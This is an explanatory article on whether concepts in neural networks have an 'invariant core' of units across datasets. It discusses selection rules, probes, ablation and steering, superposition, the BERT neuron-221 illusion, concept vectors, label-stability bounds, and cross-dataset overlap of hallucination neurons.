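# Invariant cores in neural concept representations

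## What would it mean for a concept to have an invariant core?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a piece of computer code, into an output through many layers of arithmetic. Interpretability researchers try to work out what the numbers inside those layers represent. They often pick a concept that people can name, such as the plural in grammar or the loop in programming, and look for the parts of the network that respond to it. The parts they find depend on the inputs they use. According to the invariant core idea, some parts appear with every dataset and carry the concept itself, while the rest reflect the particular data.

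Suppose two researchers want to know which parts of the same language model respond to for loops, the code that repeats an instruction for every item in a list. One uses a folder of beginners' Python exercises, where almost every loop counts from one number to another and prints something. The other uses the source code of a large web service, where the loops run over database records, deep inside functions, with error handling close by. The two researchers' lists of parts only partly overlap. The shared parts might be the model's representation of the loop, or they might respond to something else that the exercises and the web service have in common.

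### From inputs to a set of units

A neuron is one coordinate of a network layer. It combines numbers from earlier in the network and outputs a single number, its activation, at each position of the input (a position is roughly a word, or a symbol in code). OpenCoder-1.5B, the code model that Wilam (2026) examined in *Calibrated concept profiles*, has 24 layers with 6,144 such neurons each, 147,456 in all. Wilam splits the reading of a concept into two choices: the inputs, and the arithmetic that turns activations into one statement per neuron. For the for loop it could go like this:

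1. Collect inputs that contain a for loop and inputs that do not.
2. Run the model on all of them and record every neuron's activation at a fixed place, such as the first word of a statement.
3. Give each neuron a score, for instance its average activation on the loops minus its average on the rest.
4. Keep the neurons whose score clears a threshold. Wilam keeps the top 5%, which comes to 7,373 neurons.

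The same steps work on attention heads, the components that move information from one position to another, and on features that a second network learns from the activations. "Unit" means any component whose activity a researcher can read on its own.

A neuron's activation differs from one for loop to the next because the variable names, nesting and neighbouring lines differ. The score is therefore an average over a population of inputs that somebody chose. The population from which the dataset is drawn is called the distribution, and it includes everything that tends to accompany the concept there. Hand-written templates fix all the surroundings of the loop, usually without anyone stating that choice, while passages from a corpus of real code leave the surroundings uncontrolled. Wilam considers templates too rigid and corpus samples too loose.

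### The core as an intersection

Write U for the network's units and R for the selection rule, with its threshold τ. For distributions D₁, …, D_k the rule returns the sets

S_i = R(D_i, τ) ⊆ U, for i = 1, …, k,

and the invariant core is whatever they all contain:

C = S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ S_k.

Researchers often compare two sets using the Jaccard overlap, J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|, which is the number of units the sets share divided by the number in either. It ranges from 0 for disjoint sets to 1 for identical ones.

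A core in this sense depends on which distributions were tried. Adding another can shrink the core or leave it unchanged, but never enlarge it, so the core from three collections of Python is an upper bound on the core from those three and a fourth. Collections that resemble each other will also easily give a large core. The mixture inside a distribution matters too. When Wilam changed the proportions of the surroundings in which each construct appeared, the neuron scores moved by a median of 2.34 times as much as when he drew fresh prompts from the original mixture.

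The size of the core also depends on the threshold, which can be lenient enough to include the whole network or strict enough to leave nothing. Even in between, some overlap is due to chance. If each of k sets were an independent random 5% of OpenCoder's neurons, the expected size of their intersection would be 147,456 × 0.05^k, or about 369 neurons for two distributions, 18 for three and 1 for four. Real selections are not independent, because a neuron that is active on all code can pass the threshold in every distribution without being specific to loops. Comparing against the core of an unrelated concept is therefore a stricter test than comparing against chance.

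Some results hold when the settings change. *NeurFlow* (2025) looks for "core concept neurons" in image classifiers, up to 16 for each neuron under study. When it varied a parameter of the selection rule from 30 to 190, on average at least 14 of the 16 stayed the same as at the baseline of 50. The cap of 16 stayed fixed, so this check did not test the effect of keeping more or fewer neurons. *CSP-Atlas* (Wilam, 2026) is a closer precedent for the definition above. It intersected the neurons active for a Python construct across many contexts and found a non-empty intersection at all nine threshold settings.

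Whether a concept appears to have much of a core can depend on the rule used to rank neurons. In *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, Antverg and Belinkov (2021) used three methods to rank the 768 neurons in a layer of multilingual BERT, a language model trained on text in many languages, by their importance for grammatical attributes such as number and gender. Linear uses the weights of a trained linear classifier. Gaussian adds neurons one at a time, according to how much each helps a classifier that assumes bell-shaped activations. Probeless trains no classifier and uses the difference in a neuron's average activation between, say, singular and plural words. Under Probeless, number in Spanish and number in French shared 70 of their top 100 neurons, a Jaccard overlap of 70/130, or 0.54, where chance would give 13 shared neurons. Gaussian rarely showed any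 consistency across languages. On the same data, all three rankings agreed on more neurons than chance would predict. Even so, someone who used only Probeless would report a sizeable cross-language core for number, while someone who used only Gaussian might well report none.

### Stable with respect to what?

"Stable" has at least four senses here, and each calls for its own experiment.

A set can be stable under resampling, meaning that a researcher who draws new examples from the same distribution gets nearly the same units. Resampling measures the noise in the selection. When Wilam drew the for-loop prompts twice, keeping the shapes of the loops and changing their surroundings, the two top-5% sets shared 87% of their members (a Jaccard overlap of 0.77). That figure is the practical ceiling for any comparison between distributions, so two collections of code whose sets share 80% would be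 almost as alike as this method can show. More data from the beginners' exercises will improve this kind of stability, but it will only identify more exactly the units that those exercises select.

The definition of the core requires stability across datasets. Stability across input formats is narrower because the content stays the same and only the wording, layout or prompt template changes. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, propose measuring format stability by paraphrasing each input and checking whether an intervention on the units still has the same effect. A set of units that passes this test might still fail on a new dataset where the loops or their surroundings are different.

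Stability across training runs is harder to define because each run produces a different network. Neuron 300 in one network has no particular connection to neuron 300 in a network that started from different random weights, so the intersection is undefined until someone has matched the units of one network to those of the other.

### Four claims about a core

A researcher who announces an invariant core for the for loop could mean any of these:

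- The same units recur, in that the rule selects them on every distribution.
- What they encode transfers, so that a way of telling loops from other code by these units on one distribution also works on a new one.
- They respond to the loop and not to its companions, such as the word "for" or the indented lines underneath.
- The model uses them when it deals with loops.

Each of these can be true while the next one is false.

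Researchers test transfer with a probe, a simple classifier they train to read a concept from a network's activations. Transfer is how well the probe does on a distribution it was not trained on. A linear probe computes a score s(h) = w·h + b, where h is the list of activations and w holds one weight per neuron. The weights define a direction, which combines the activations of many neurons into a single quantity. A common measure of success is AUROC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

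Now suppose that a neuron averages 2 on loops and 1 on other code in the exercises, but 1 on loops and 2 on other code in the web service. Probeless ranks neurons by the absolute difference between these averages, so it could select this neuron both times. If all the selected neurons behaved this way, the two sets could match perfectly, with a Jaccard overlap of 1. But a probe trained on the exercises would fail to transfer to the web service, ranking its examples backwards with an AUROC below 0.5.

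Transfer without specificity is easier to achieve. Every Python for loop contains the word "for", so a probe that detects the word will do well on loops from any codebase. The word is a confound, a property that tends to occur with the concept and that researchers can mistake for it. Barez and colleagues give the example of a probe for parts of speech that instead detects how common a word is. In a control task, a standard safeguard, researchers train the same probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from the accuracy on the real labels. This exposes a probe that merely memorises, but does little to expose one that detects a confound, because that probe has found real information in the network about a different property.

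There are two basic causal tests of whether the model uses the units. Ablation removes units, or sets their activations to zero, to see what the model does worse. Steering adds a vector to the activations, h′ = h + αv, to push the output in a chosen direction. The vector v is often the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and α sets the strength. Antverg and Belinkov tried both kinds of intervention, and their results show that a model does not necessarily use the information a probe can read. Gaussian had been the best ranking for reading an attribute from a small number of neurons, but shifting the neurons it selected generally changed the model's output less than shifting those that Probeless selected.

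The two interventions also had very different effects when applied to the same neurons. For gender in Spanish, zeroing the top 50 Probeless neurons in layer 2 gave an error rate of 1%. Shifting those 50 towards the average for the other gender gave an error rate of 49%, and in 37% of all predictions the model produced the right word with the wrong gender, which is the intended error. An ablation that has little effect is therefore weak evidence that the model doesn't use a set of units, because other units may hold the same information and compensate. This is why Barez and colleagues separate necessity, the share of performance lost when the units are removed, from sufficiency, the share that remains when only those units keep their activations. They also ask for a comparison with random sets of the same size.

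The intervention caused some other mistake in about one prediction in eight (the gap between 49% and 37%), which suggests that these neurons were involved in more than gender.

### Why neurons are shared

The usual explanation for neurons that respond to several features is superposition, which *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) defines as a network representing more features than it has dimensions. A feature is, roughly, a property of the input that the network tracks. An n-dimensional space has room for only n perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A network can therefore give each feature its own direction, with some interference, so that when one feature is active, others look slightly active too. This interference does little harm if features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from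 most inputs, because two features are then seldom active at once.

Elhage and colleagues showed this in very small networks, one of which had to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest, but when each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five as the corners of a pentagon. Five features can't each have their own axis when there are only two, so each axis has to help represent several features. A neuron that corresponds to such an axis is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things.

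This makes a separate set of neurons for every concept unlikely. Non-overlapping sets need at least one neuron per concept, so a layer with more concepts than neurons cannot provide them. Larger sets lower the limit further. At 100 neurons per concept, a 768-neuron layer has room for only seven non-overlapping sets, fewer than the 13 attributes Antverg and Belinkov looked at. A concept can still have a core, because the same neurons can recur for loops on every distribution and also for a dozen other constructs. But it is then hard to argue that those neurons are specific to loops just because they always recur.

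*In Search of Grandmother Cells* (Knauer and Rodner, 2026) searched TabPFN, a model for tables of data, for neurons exclusive to one medical diagnosis code. Its selectivity measure divides how strongly a neuron stands out for one code by the sum of that value over all codes, so an exclusive neuron would score 1. The best neuron scored 0.73, and most were not selective at all. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) tested the compression idea on features that a model had learned from ordinary text. A dense layer of 1,024 neurons learned to imitate a sparse layer of 8,192 with a normalised error of 0.078, so an eighth of the neurons can do nearly the same job, at least in that layer.

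Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models. Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can also arise when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own, so finding them does not prove superposition. Superposition also limits how many active features a single linear map can recover. According to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), in theoretical models the layer's width must grow nearly with the square of the number of active features for such a map to recover every combination of them. Methods that search for a sparse solution can work with a width that grows only in proportion to that number.

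Researchers try to exploit that sparsity with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to approximate each list of activations as a sum of a few learned features, h ≈ Dz, where the columns of D are the feature directions and most entries of z are zero. There are usually many more features than neurons, so each feature has a better chance of representing one thing, and researchers can look for a core among features instead. This adds another choice to the list, because the features depend on how the autoencoder was trained. According to Barez and colleagues, retraining it on the same data with a different random seed often recovers fewer than half of them.

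## Why can one unit seem to encode different concepts in different datasets?

Unless the network is retrained, a neuron computes the same function of its input on every dataset. The concept it appears to encode can still change completely between datasets, because people often interpret a neuron by looking at the inputs that activate it most, and those inputs come from whatever dataset they have.

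### Neuron 221

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, ran 624,712 sentences through an unmodified English BERT model. The sentences came from four collections: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of Wikipedia, and online novels. For each sentence, they recorded the 768 final-layer activations at a special marker that researchers commonly use as a summary of the whole sentence. These activations are the sentence's embedding, a point in 768-dimensional space. Taking one neuron at a time, the researchers then selected the ten sentences from each collection with the highest activation.

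The top sentences for neuron 221 had a clear theme in each of these three collections:

- In the Quora questions, people ask what a song means, for instance one by Eric Clapton or Johnny Cash.
- In the question-answering passages, the sentences open with a date and report an event, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940.
- In the novels, a character takes something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

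Someone with only the Quora data would probably have called this a song-title neuron.

To find out how common this is, Bolukbasi and colleagues annotated the ten top-activating sentences for each of 25 randomly chosen neurons and 33 random directions, plus 29 sets of ten randomly chosen sentences. Two annotators judged each set, knowing which dataset the sentences came from but not whether they were top-activating or random. Any property, including sentence length, could count as a pattern if at least three of the ten sentences shared it.

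Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets and 14% of the random sets. The neurons' patterns also covered more of the ten sentences, 6.8 on average compared with 5.1 in the random sets that had a pattern. But the patterns did not carry over between collections, and a neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections.

The random directions did as well as the neurons, with a pattern in 82% of sets. We have no particular reason to expect BERT to represent a concept along a random direction, so a coherent list of top sentences is weak evidence that a unit encodes anything, even on the dataset that produced the list.

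### Where the patterns come from

The four collections occupy different regions of the embedding space, and a linear classifier could identify a sentence's collection from its embedding with high accuracy. Sorting each collection's sentences by one neuron's activation finds those at the far end of its region along that neuron's axis. The top sentences from different collections can lie far apart in the other 767 dimensions, though their activations on that neuron may be similar. When Bolukbasi and colleagues compared pairs of collections across all neurons, the ranges of the top ten activations overlapped in 38% of cases.

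This explains why the patterns differ, but not why they exist. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute their existence to local coherence. BERT places similar sentences close together, so ten sentences from the same region of the space will resemble one another whichever axis was used to find them. If so, the top ten should lie about as close to each other as they do to their nearest neighbours in the full space. The researchers scored how well the two sets of distances matched. The score averaged 0.026 where annotators had found a pattern and 0.010 where they had not (p = 0.0004). It was higher where they had found a pattern in all four collections, but the difference was significant at the 5% level only for Quora and the novels.

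Unusual sentences made some of the top-ten lists look alike. In the Quora data, the 1% of sentences farthest from the others filled 48% of all top-ten places, and one question about a Snoop Dogg lyric was in the top ten of 56 neurons. These sentences don't fully explain the illusion, because it persisted after the researchers removed the most distant 1%, and then 10%, of sentences. The annotators also contributed to it. One reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6, so some of the patterns probably depended on who was reading the sentences.

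### Local, dataset-level and global concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish concepts by how far a direction for them extends:

- A local concept is only a cluster. Sentences about mathematics may sit together without there being any direction that leads to more and more of them.
- A dataset-level concept has a direction, but this works only in the region that one dataset occupies.
- A global concept has a direction that works everywhere. From any starting point, moving along it leads to more sentences with the concept.

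Since the pattern for neuron 221 changes with the collection, it cannot come from a global concept.

To look for global directions, the researchers used words as stand-ins for concepts. They took 915 words and punctuation marks that appear at least 100 times in every collection. For each neuron, they divided a collection into five equal groups, from lowest to highest activation, and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups. If the order of the groups were random, a steady rise or fall would happen 2/5! of the time, or 1.7%.

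| Number of collections | Neuron–word pairs with a steady trend in every one |
|---|---|
| One | 22.7% to 29.6% |
| Two | 7.4% to 10.9% |
| Three | 3.0% to 4.2% |
| All four | 1.9% |

This is the shrinking intersection from the definition of an invariant core. Only about one in fourteen of the trends found in a single collection holds up in all four. Still, 1.9% is well above the 0.5% expected if trends in the four collections were independent, so BERT seems to have some global directions. The words with the most steady trends are nearly all punctuation or function words, such as the quotation mark, "can" and "is". This suggests that grammar and style are more global than topics like songs or battles, although "god" is also high on the list.

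A word can have a steady trend in two collections but in opposite directions. For Quora and the novels, 9.2% of pairs had a steady trend in both, but only 7.8% moved in the same direction. In the other 1.4%, the word became more common with higher activation in one collection and less common in the other. A method that ignores the sign of the trend would count these pairs as agreement.

Top-ten lists can also hide a global concept. If a neuron's axis combines ten global concepts, its top ten sentences could each show a different one, and an annotator would see no pattern.

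### Pool tables and horses

The same problem occurs with images, even when human labels replace the annotators' impressions. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) labelled the neurons of a network that recognises scenes, such as bedrooms and cornfields. They did this twice, once with 19,733 images from ADE20k and once with 10,103 from Pascal, two collections in which people have marked the objects. They used Network Dissection, which compares the areas of the images where a neuron is strongly active with the areas marked as, say, a horse. Each concept's score is the Jaccard overlap of the two areas, and the neuron gets the label of the highest-scoring concept if that score exceeds 0.04.

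In the network's penultimate layer, 123 neurons passed that threshold on both datasets, and 69 of them received very different labels. Neuron 239 was labeled a pool-table neuron on ADE20k and a horse neuron on Pascal. Neuron 257's label changed from "tent" to "bus". Other labels hardly changed, such as neuron 9's, which went from "plant" to "potted plant".

Ramaswamy and colleagues concluded that polysemanticity was not the reason the labels differed. A polysemantic neuron, such as one that responds to both pool tables and horses, could get either label. But when the researchers scored each of the 69 neurons for its other label as well, only 7 responded strongly to both concepts.

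That check may undercount the neurons that respond to both concepts, and the true number could well be higher than 7. If a concept is rare in a dataset, its overlap with a neuron's active area will be low even if the neuron responds to every example, because most of the active area must lie elsewhere. Dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. The datasets also use different names, so a vehicle labeled "bus" in Pascal can be labeled "autobus" in ADE20k. Nine of the 69 neurons had the Pascal label "bus", and all nine scored 0.0 for "bus" on ADE20k, which may reflect the vocabulary more than the neurons. The change of label is harder to explain this way, since "autobus" was available for neuron 257 on ADE20k and "tent" still scored higher.

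Images with the same label can also be quite different between datasets. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or animal on a bed, with little of the room visible, while ADE20k's show whole bedrooms.

### Directions depend on the data too

A direction across many neurons might be more stable than a single neuron. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this with concept activation vectors, the directions that linear probes learn when they separate examples of a concept from other examples. For each of 32 concepts, all present in at least 1% of the combined images, they trained one vector on ADE20k and another on Pascal. The probes worked well, with an average AUROC of 0.92 on ADE20k and 0.88 on Pascal.

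Yet the two vectors for the same concept were not very similar. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged 0.087 and ranged from −0.024 for "rock" to 0.267 for "ceiling". Two random directions in a layer of this size (512 neurons) typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.04 of zero, so the two "rock" vectors were no more alike than random ones. Each still recognised rocks in its own collection, with AUROCs of 0.93 and 0.83.

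A low cosine does not prove that the probes detect different things. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation, and one probe puts all its weight on the first while the other puts all its weight on the second. The weight vectors are perpendicular, but the two probes score each image identically. A researcher would have to test the ADE20k "rock" vector on Pascal to find out whether it encodes rocks in general.

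The examples *without* the concept matter as well. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, trained vectors for clinical concepts in a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer. When they used images in which the feature was absent as the negative examples, the vector for regular vascular structures was most similar to the one for irregular vascular structures (a cosine of 0.11). Its similarity to every other concept was zero or negative. These two concepts are supposed to be opposites. The researchers suspect the shared negative examples, and it is easy to see how this could happen if the vector is a difference of averages:

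v_regular = average(regular) − average(absent)

v_irregular = average(irregular) − average(absent)

Both contain the step from "absent" to "present", which could outweigh the difference between regular and irregular. The pattern disappeared when the negatives were random images, but the probes were then only 50% to 65% accurate. Nicolson and colleagues did not trust either version.

More examples would not settle which vector is right. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, kept the concept examples fixed and drew N random negative examples from one pool, over and over. The variance of the resulting vectors fell roughly as 1/N for images, tables, text and combined image-and-text models. They also proved, under mild conditions, that the vector β_N from logistic regression approaches a limit β_∞:

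√N (β_N − β_∞) → a normal distribution with mean zero.

But β_∞ depends on the pool and on the concept examples. Using ten times as many negatives from ADE20k cuts the variance to a tenth, and the vector converges to the limit for ADE20k. If Pascal has a different limit, the two vectors will still differ however large N becomes.

### What a larger dataset can guarantee

Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, worked out the same limitation for neuron labels while trying to show when a label is reliable. They treat labelling a neuron as roughly the inverse of machine learning, because it searches for a concept that matches a given neuron rather than a network that matches given human labels. This lets them apply the theory of overfitting. With many candidate concepts and few images, some concept will match the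 neuron by chance.

Let f(x) be the neuron's activation on input x, c(x) the probability that x has the concept, and C a finite set of candidate concepts. The similarity sim(f, c) is how well the two match over the whole distribution. For a neuron reduced to on or off, it could be the accuracy, P(f(x) = c(x)). A researcher has only n inputs, so they calculate an estimate, ŝim(f, c), and choose the concept with the highest one. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate satisfies

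|ŝim(f, c) − sim(f, c)| ≤ r(δ/|C|),

where r(δ) is the margin of error for a single concept at confidence 1 − δ. Dividing δ by the number of candidates allows for the many chances to be wrong. With 1,000 concepts and δ = 0.05, each estimate may have only a 0.00005 chance of exceeding its margin, which keeps the chance that *any* of them does so at or below 0.05.

For accuracy, r(δ) = √(ln(2/δ) / 2n). With 10,000 images, 1,000 candidates and 95% confidence, the margin is

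√(ln(40,000) / 20,000) ≈ 0.023.

All 1,000 estimates are then within 2.3 percentage points of their true values. The chosen concept might be 2.3 points worse than its estimate and the best one 2.3 points better, so the chosen concept is at most 4.6 points worse than the best.

For AUROC, the margin also depends on ρ, the share of images that contain the concept, because 2n becomes 2ρ(1 − ρ)n. If one image in a thousand contains it, the same 10,000 images give

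√(ln(40,000) / (2 × 0.001 × 0.999 × 10,000)) ≈ 0.73.

This bound is useless because a measured AUROC of 1 would be compatible with a true value of 0.27, which is worse than guessing. The sample has only about ten images with the concept, and reducing the margin to 0.023 would take about ten million images.

Accuracy has a much tighter bound here, but that does not make it the better measure for rare concepts. In one of Yan and colleagues' simulations, a concept is present in 0.1% of inputs, and a neuron is on for 5% of inputs, including 90% of those with the concept. The concept is present only 1.8% of the time when the neuron is on, yet the neuron's accuracy is 95%, and a neuron that was never on would have an accuracy of 99.9%.

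Yan and colleagues also measure how stable a label is under resampling. Their bootstrap procedure draws a new dataset of the same size from the existing one, with replacement, and labels the neuron again. After 100 rounds, they collect the most frequent labels until these account for at least 95 rounds. The neuron then has a set of candidate concepts instead of a single label. (The same resampling can test a selected set of neurons.)

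Stability varied widely between networks. With Network Dissection, the most frequent label won 91.3% of rounds on average in one image network, ViT-B/16, but only 27.8% in another, ConvNeXt-Base. In ConvNeXt-Base, it took about seven labels to cover 90% of rounds.

The set is guaranteed to contain the right concept only if that concept is among the candidates and beats every other by a margin Δ. With accuracy as the metric, and the same 10,000 images and 1,000 candidates, the chance of a wrong label in one round is at most 2,000 × e^(−5,000Δ²). This bound is 0.7% for Δ = 0.05, but for Δ = 0.02 it is above 1 and guarantees nothing. The proof also assumes the rounds are independent even though they all reuse the same images, which probably makes the guarantee too optimistic.

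### When the distribution changes

Both guarantees limit sampling error, assuming that the inputs are independent draws from one distribution and that sim(f, c) is the match on that distribution. Changing the distribution from P to Q adds a second error, |sim_P(f, c) − sim_Q(f, c)|, which does not depend on n. For accuracy, this error can be as large as the total variation distance between P and Q, which is close to 1 when a classifier can almost always tell the two apart. BERT's four collections were easy to tell apart, so a general bound based on this distance would allow almost any change in sim(f, c).

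Ten million more Quora questions would therefore show very precisely which concept fits neuron 221, but only on Quora. Bootstrapping them might well return song titles every time. Similarly, more X-rays from one hospital would not reveal that a supposed lung-opacity neuron responds to that hospital's markings.

We can only measure the size of the second error on other data. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) cite the BERT illusion as a reason to choose the dataset carefully or to confirm explanations on several datasets. *Position* (2026), a paper on the science of AI training, sets a stricter requirement that an explanation identifying a real mechanism should also predict what happens on inputs that preserve the mechanism but break competing shortcuts.

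*How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) made such a measurement on sparse autoencoder features in Gemma-3-27B, a multilingual language model. A second language model had labelled each feature from the text that activated it most. For 300 English sentences, Karne selected features that were active on both the original and a Russian paraphrase, and whose labels described content. If the label is right, the feature should also be active on the same sentence in Serbian. Serbian can be written in the Latin or Cyrillic alphabet, and converting between them changes only the letters.

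At layer 53, the features missed 7.3% of English paraphrases, 15.4% of the original Russian sentences, 25.6% of the sentences in Serbian Latin and 34.6% of those in Serbian Cyrillic. One feature from layer 40, labeled "Olympic athletes", was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Serbian Latin, but not in Serbian Cyrillic.

The comparison with English and Russian somewhat exaggerates the drop, because Karne selected features that were active in those languages. The comparison between the two alphabets does not have this problem, because neither was used in the selection. Unlike neuron 221, these features did not appear to switch to another concept. Their labels were largely accurate on the text that had produced them, but applied to a narrower range of inputs than their wording suggests. The model may still represent the content it seems to miss, because a more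 general feature could be active instead, but Karne did not test this.

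## How far do the neurons selected for one concept agree across datasets?

So far we have looked at single units whose apparent concept changed with the data. We can also choose one concept, select neurons for it on each dataset, and count the neurons that recur. Hallucination suits this comparison because several groups have looked for neurons associated with it using nearly the same method. A language model hallucinates when it gives a fluent, plausible answer that is false or unsupported.

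### How the selection works

Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, searched six language models for neurons that predict hallucination. They used TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, and proceeded as follows:

1. Ask the model each question ten times, with some randomness in its answers. Keep 1,000 questions that it gets right every time and 1,000 that it gets wrong every time, leaving out those where it declines to answer.
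2. Have another model, GPT-4o, mark the words that contain the answer itself.
3. Measure how much each neuron contributes to its layer's output, and average this over the marked words and, separately, over the other words.
4. Train a linear classifier to separate the marked words of false answers from everything else, including the marked words of true answers.
5. Keep the neurons with positive weights.

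The contribution in step 3 compares two vectors. A neuron's activation, multiplied by its output weights, gives a vector h_j, and the layer's output h is the sum of these vectors over all its neurons. The contribution is the ratio of their lengths:

c_j = ‖h_j‖ / ‖h‖

A neuron with a high activation but tiny output weights therefore scores low. The measure is never negative, so it gives the size of a neuron's contribution but not its direction.

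The classifier in step 4 gives each neuron a weight θ_j and minimises

prediction error + λ Σ |θ_j|.

The second term, an L1 penalty, sets most weights to exactly zero, and a larger λ leaves fewer neurons. Gao and colleagues chose λ to maximise the sum of the classifier's accuracy on unseen examples and the language model's accuracy on TriviaQA with the selected neurons suppressed. Including the second accuracy guards against selecting neurons that the model needs to answer questions at all.

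Very few neurons remained, between 0.01 and 0.35 per thousand. In Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google, about 35 of 348,160 such neurons remained. The classifier was right 76.9% of the time on TriviaQA, 70.7% on NQ-Open (questions from the web), 71.0% on BioASQ (biomedical questions) and 71.9% on questions about things that do not exist. Classifiers using the same number of random neurons were right 56% to 62% of the time. Gao and colleagues concluded that the neurons capture "generalizable patterns of hallucinations rather than dataset-specific artifacts". An exception was Llama-3.1-8B, where the classifier using the selected neurons was right only 43.1% of the time on questions about nonexistent things, compared with 50.6% for random neurons.

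All these tests used neurons selected on TriviaQA. They are good evidence that what the neurons encode transfers, but they don't show whether the same neurons recur, because running the selection on BioASQ might have returned 35 different ones.

### Six kinds of wrong answer

Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained a classifier on each of six domains and tested it on all six, using five models with 3 to 8 billion parameters and 1,000 questions per domain. The AUROCs below are averages over the models, and the last column is the mean for the five domains the classifier wasn't trained on.

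| Dataset | Task | Same domain | Other five domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Answer general-knowledge questions | 0.861 | 0.589 |
| CaseHOLD | Choose a legal holding from five options | 0.796 | 0.570 |
| FinancialPhraseBank | Label the sentiment of financial text | 0.811 | 0.555 |
| ARC-Challenge | Choose the answer to a school science question | 0.802 | 0.584 |
| ETHICS | Make a yes-or-no moral judgement | 0.846 | 0.575 |
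| Devign | Decide whether code is vulnerable | 0.585 | 0.507 |

Overall, the AUROC fell from 0.783 within a domain to 0.563 across domains. Each model's AUROC fell by between 0.160 and 0.294. Vaddi and Vaddi infer that different domains involve different populations of hallucination neurons.

Vaddi and Vaddi's experiment doesn't establish how far the selected neurons agree across datasets, because they transferred the neurons and their weights together. As in the earlier for-loop example, a probe can fail to transfer even when both datasets select the same neurons. They report an average Jaccard overlap of 0.467 between sets of neurons, which for two sets of equal size means sharing about 64% of their members. But this compares classifiers trained on the *same* domain with different random seeds, so it measures noise in the selection. The paper has no corresponding figure for two different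 domains.

I also doubt that the six domains share a concept. Vaddi and Vaddi count an answer as a hallucination when it differs from the dataset's answer. On TriviaQA, such an answer is usually a false claim about the world. On FinancialPhraseBank, the model is given the whole text and labels it neutral when the dataset's label is positive. On Devign, the model misses a flaw in code. The model is wrong in all three cases, but I see no strong reason to expect one set of neurons to be involved in every kind of error.

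When a task has only two possible answers, a classifier can also predict errors by detecting the answer the model tends to miss. If a model calls almost every function safe, for example, nearly all its errors are vulnerable functions, so a classifier can predict them by detecting vulnerability, which doesn't help with moral questions. Something like this might explain why some transfers were worse than guessing. In Nemotron-4B, the classifier trained on code had an AUROC of 0.210 on ETHICS. Vaddi and Vaddi take this as a sign that neurons can predict errors in one domain and correct answers in another. But the figure comes from only 66 moral questions, and the classifier barely predicted errors even on code (AUROC 0.563).

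Transfer worked best between law and science, with scores of 0.698 and 0.722, which rose to 0.873 and 0.845 in Mistral-7B. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest that both domains rely on structured logical reasoning. The law and science datasets are also the only two that are multiple-choice, so the classifiers may have learned how a model behaves when it is unsure which listed option to pick.

### Three datasets of open questions

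Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, kept the concept more nearly fixed. They repeated the selection on TriviaQA, BioASQ and NQ-Open, all of which ask for a factual answer in the model's own words. Their procedure has five diagnostics:

- how many selected neurons correlate strongly with a neuron outside the set
- how much the set changes when they resample the training data
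- whether a classifier with a different penalty ranks the same neurons highest
- whether suppressing the selected neurons does more than suppressing random ones
- how far the sets from different datasets and models overlap

In Gemma 3 4B, the selection returned 10 neurons for TriviaQA, 8 for BioASQ and 4 for NQ-Open. TriviaQA and BioASQ shared 4 of the 14 distinct neurons in their combined sets, a Jaccard overlap of 0.286. TriviaQA and NQ-Open shared 1 of 13 (0.077), and BioASQ and NQ-Open shared none. No neuron was in all three sets, so the invariant core is empty.

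None of these overlaps could have reached 1, because the sets differ in size. Even if all 4 NQ-Open neurons had been in the TriviaQA set, the overlap would have been 4/10. Noise also limits the overlap. Resampling a single dataset gave average overlaps of 0.47 for TriviaQA, 0.69 for BioASQ and 0.45 for NQ-Open. The resamples shared many examples, so neuron sets selected using new questions would probably overlap less. Given these limits, 0.286 is a moderate overlap.

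The classifiers transferred much better than the sets overlapped:

| Trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on BioASQ | Tested on NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.811 | 0.868 | 0.721 |
| BioASQ | 0.626 | 0.969 | 0.646 |
| NQ-Open | 0.684 | 0.809 | 0.702 |

The classifiers did better than chance in all six transfers between datasets. The classifier trained on NQ-Open had an AUROC of 0.809 on BioASQ, although the neurons selected on the two datasets did not overlap. On NQ-Open, the classifier trained on TriviaQA did slightly better than the one trained on NQ-Open. Different neurons evidently carry some of the same information.

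That information may not be only about false answers. Gao and colleagues left out questions that the model declined to answer, whereas Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as incorrect, so a question the model refused all ten times went into the hallucinated group. A classifier that recognised refusals would then transfer between all three datasets without detecting any false claims. The transfer is also limited in practice. Although the BioASQ classifier ranked answers on the other datasets better than chance, it classified them no better than chance with its original threshold (a balanced accuracy of 0.50).

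### Comparisons with random neurons

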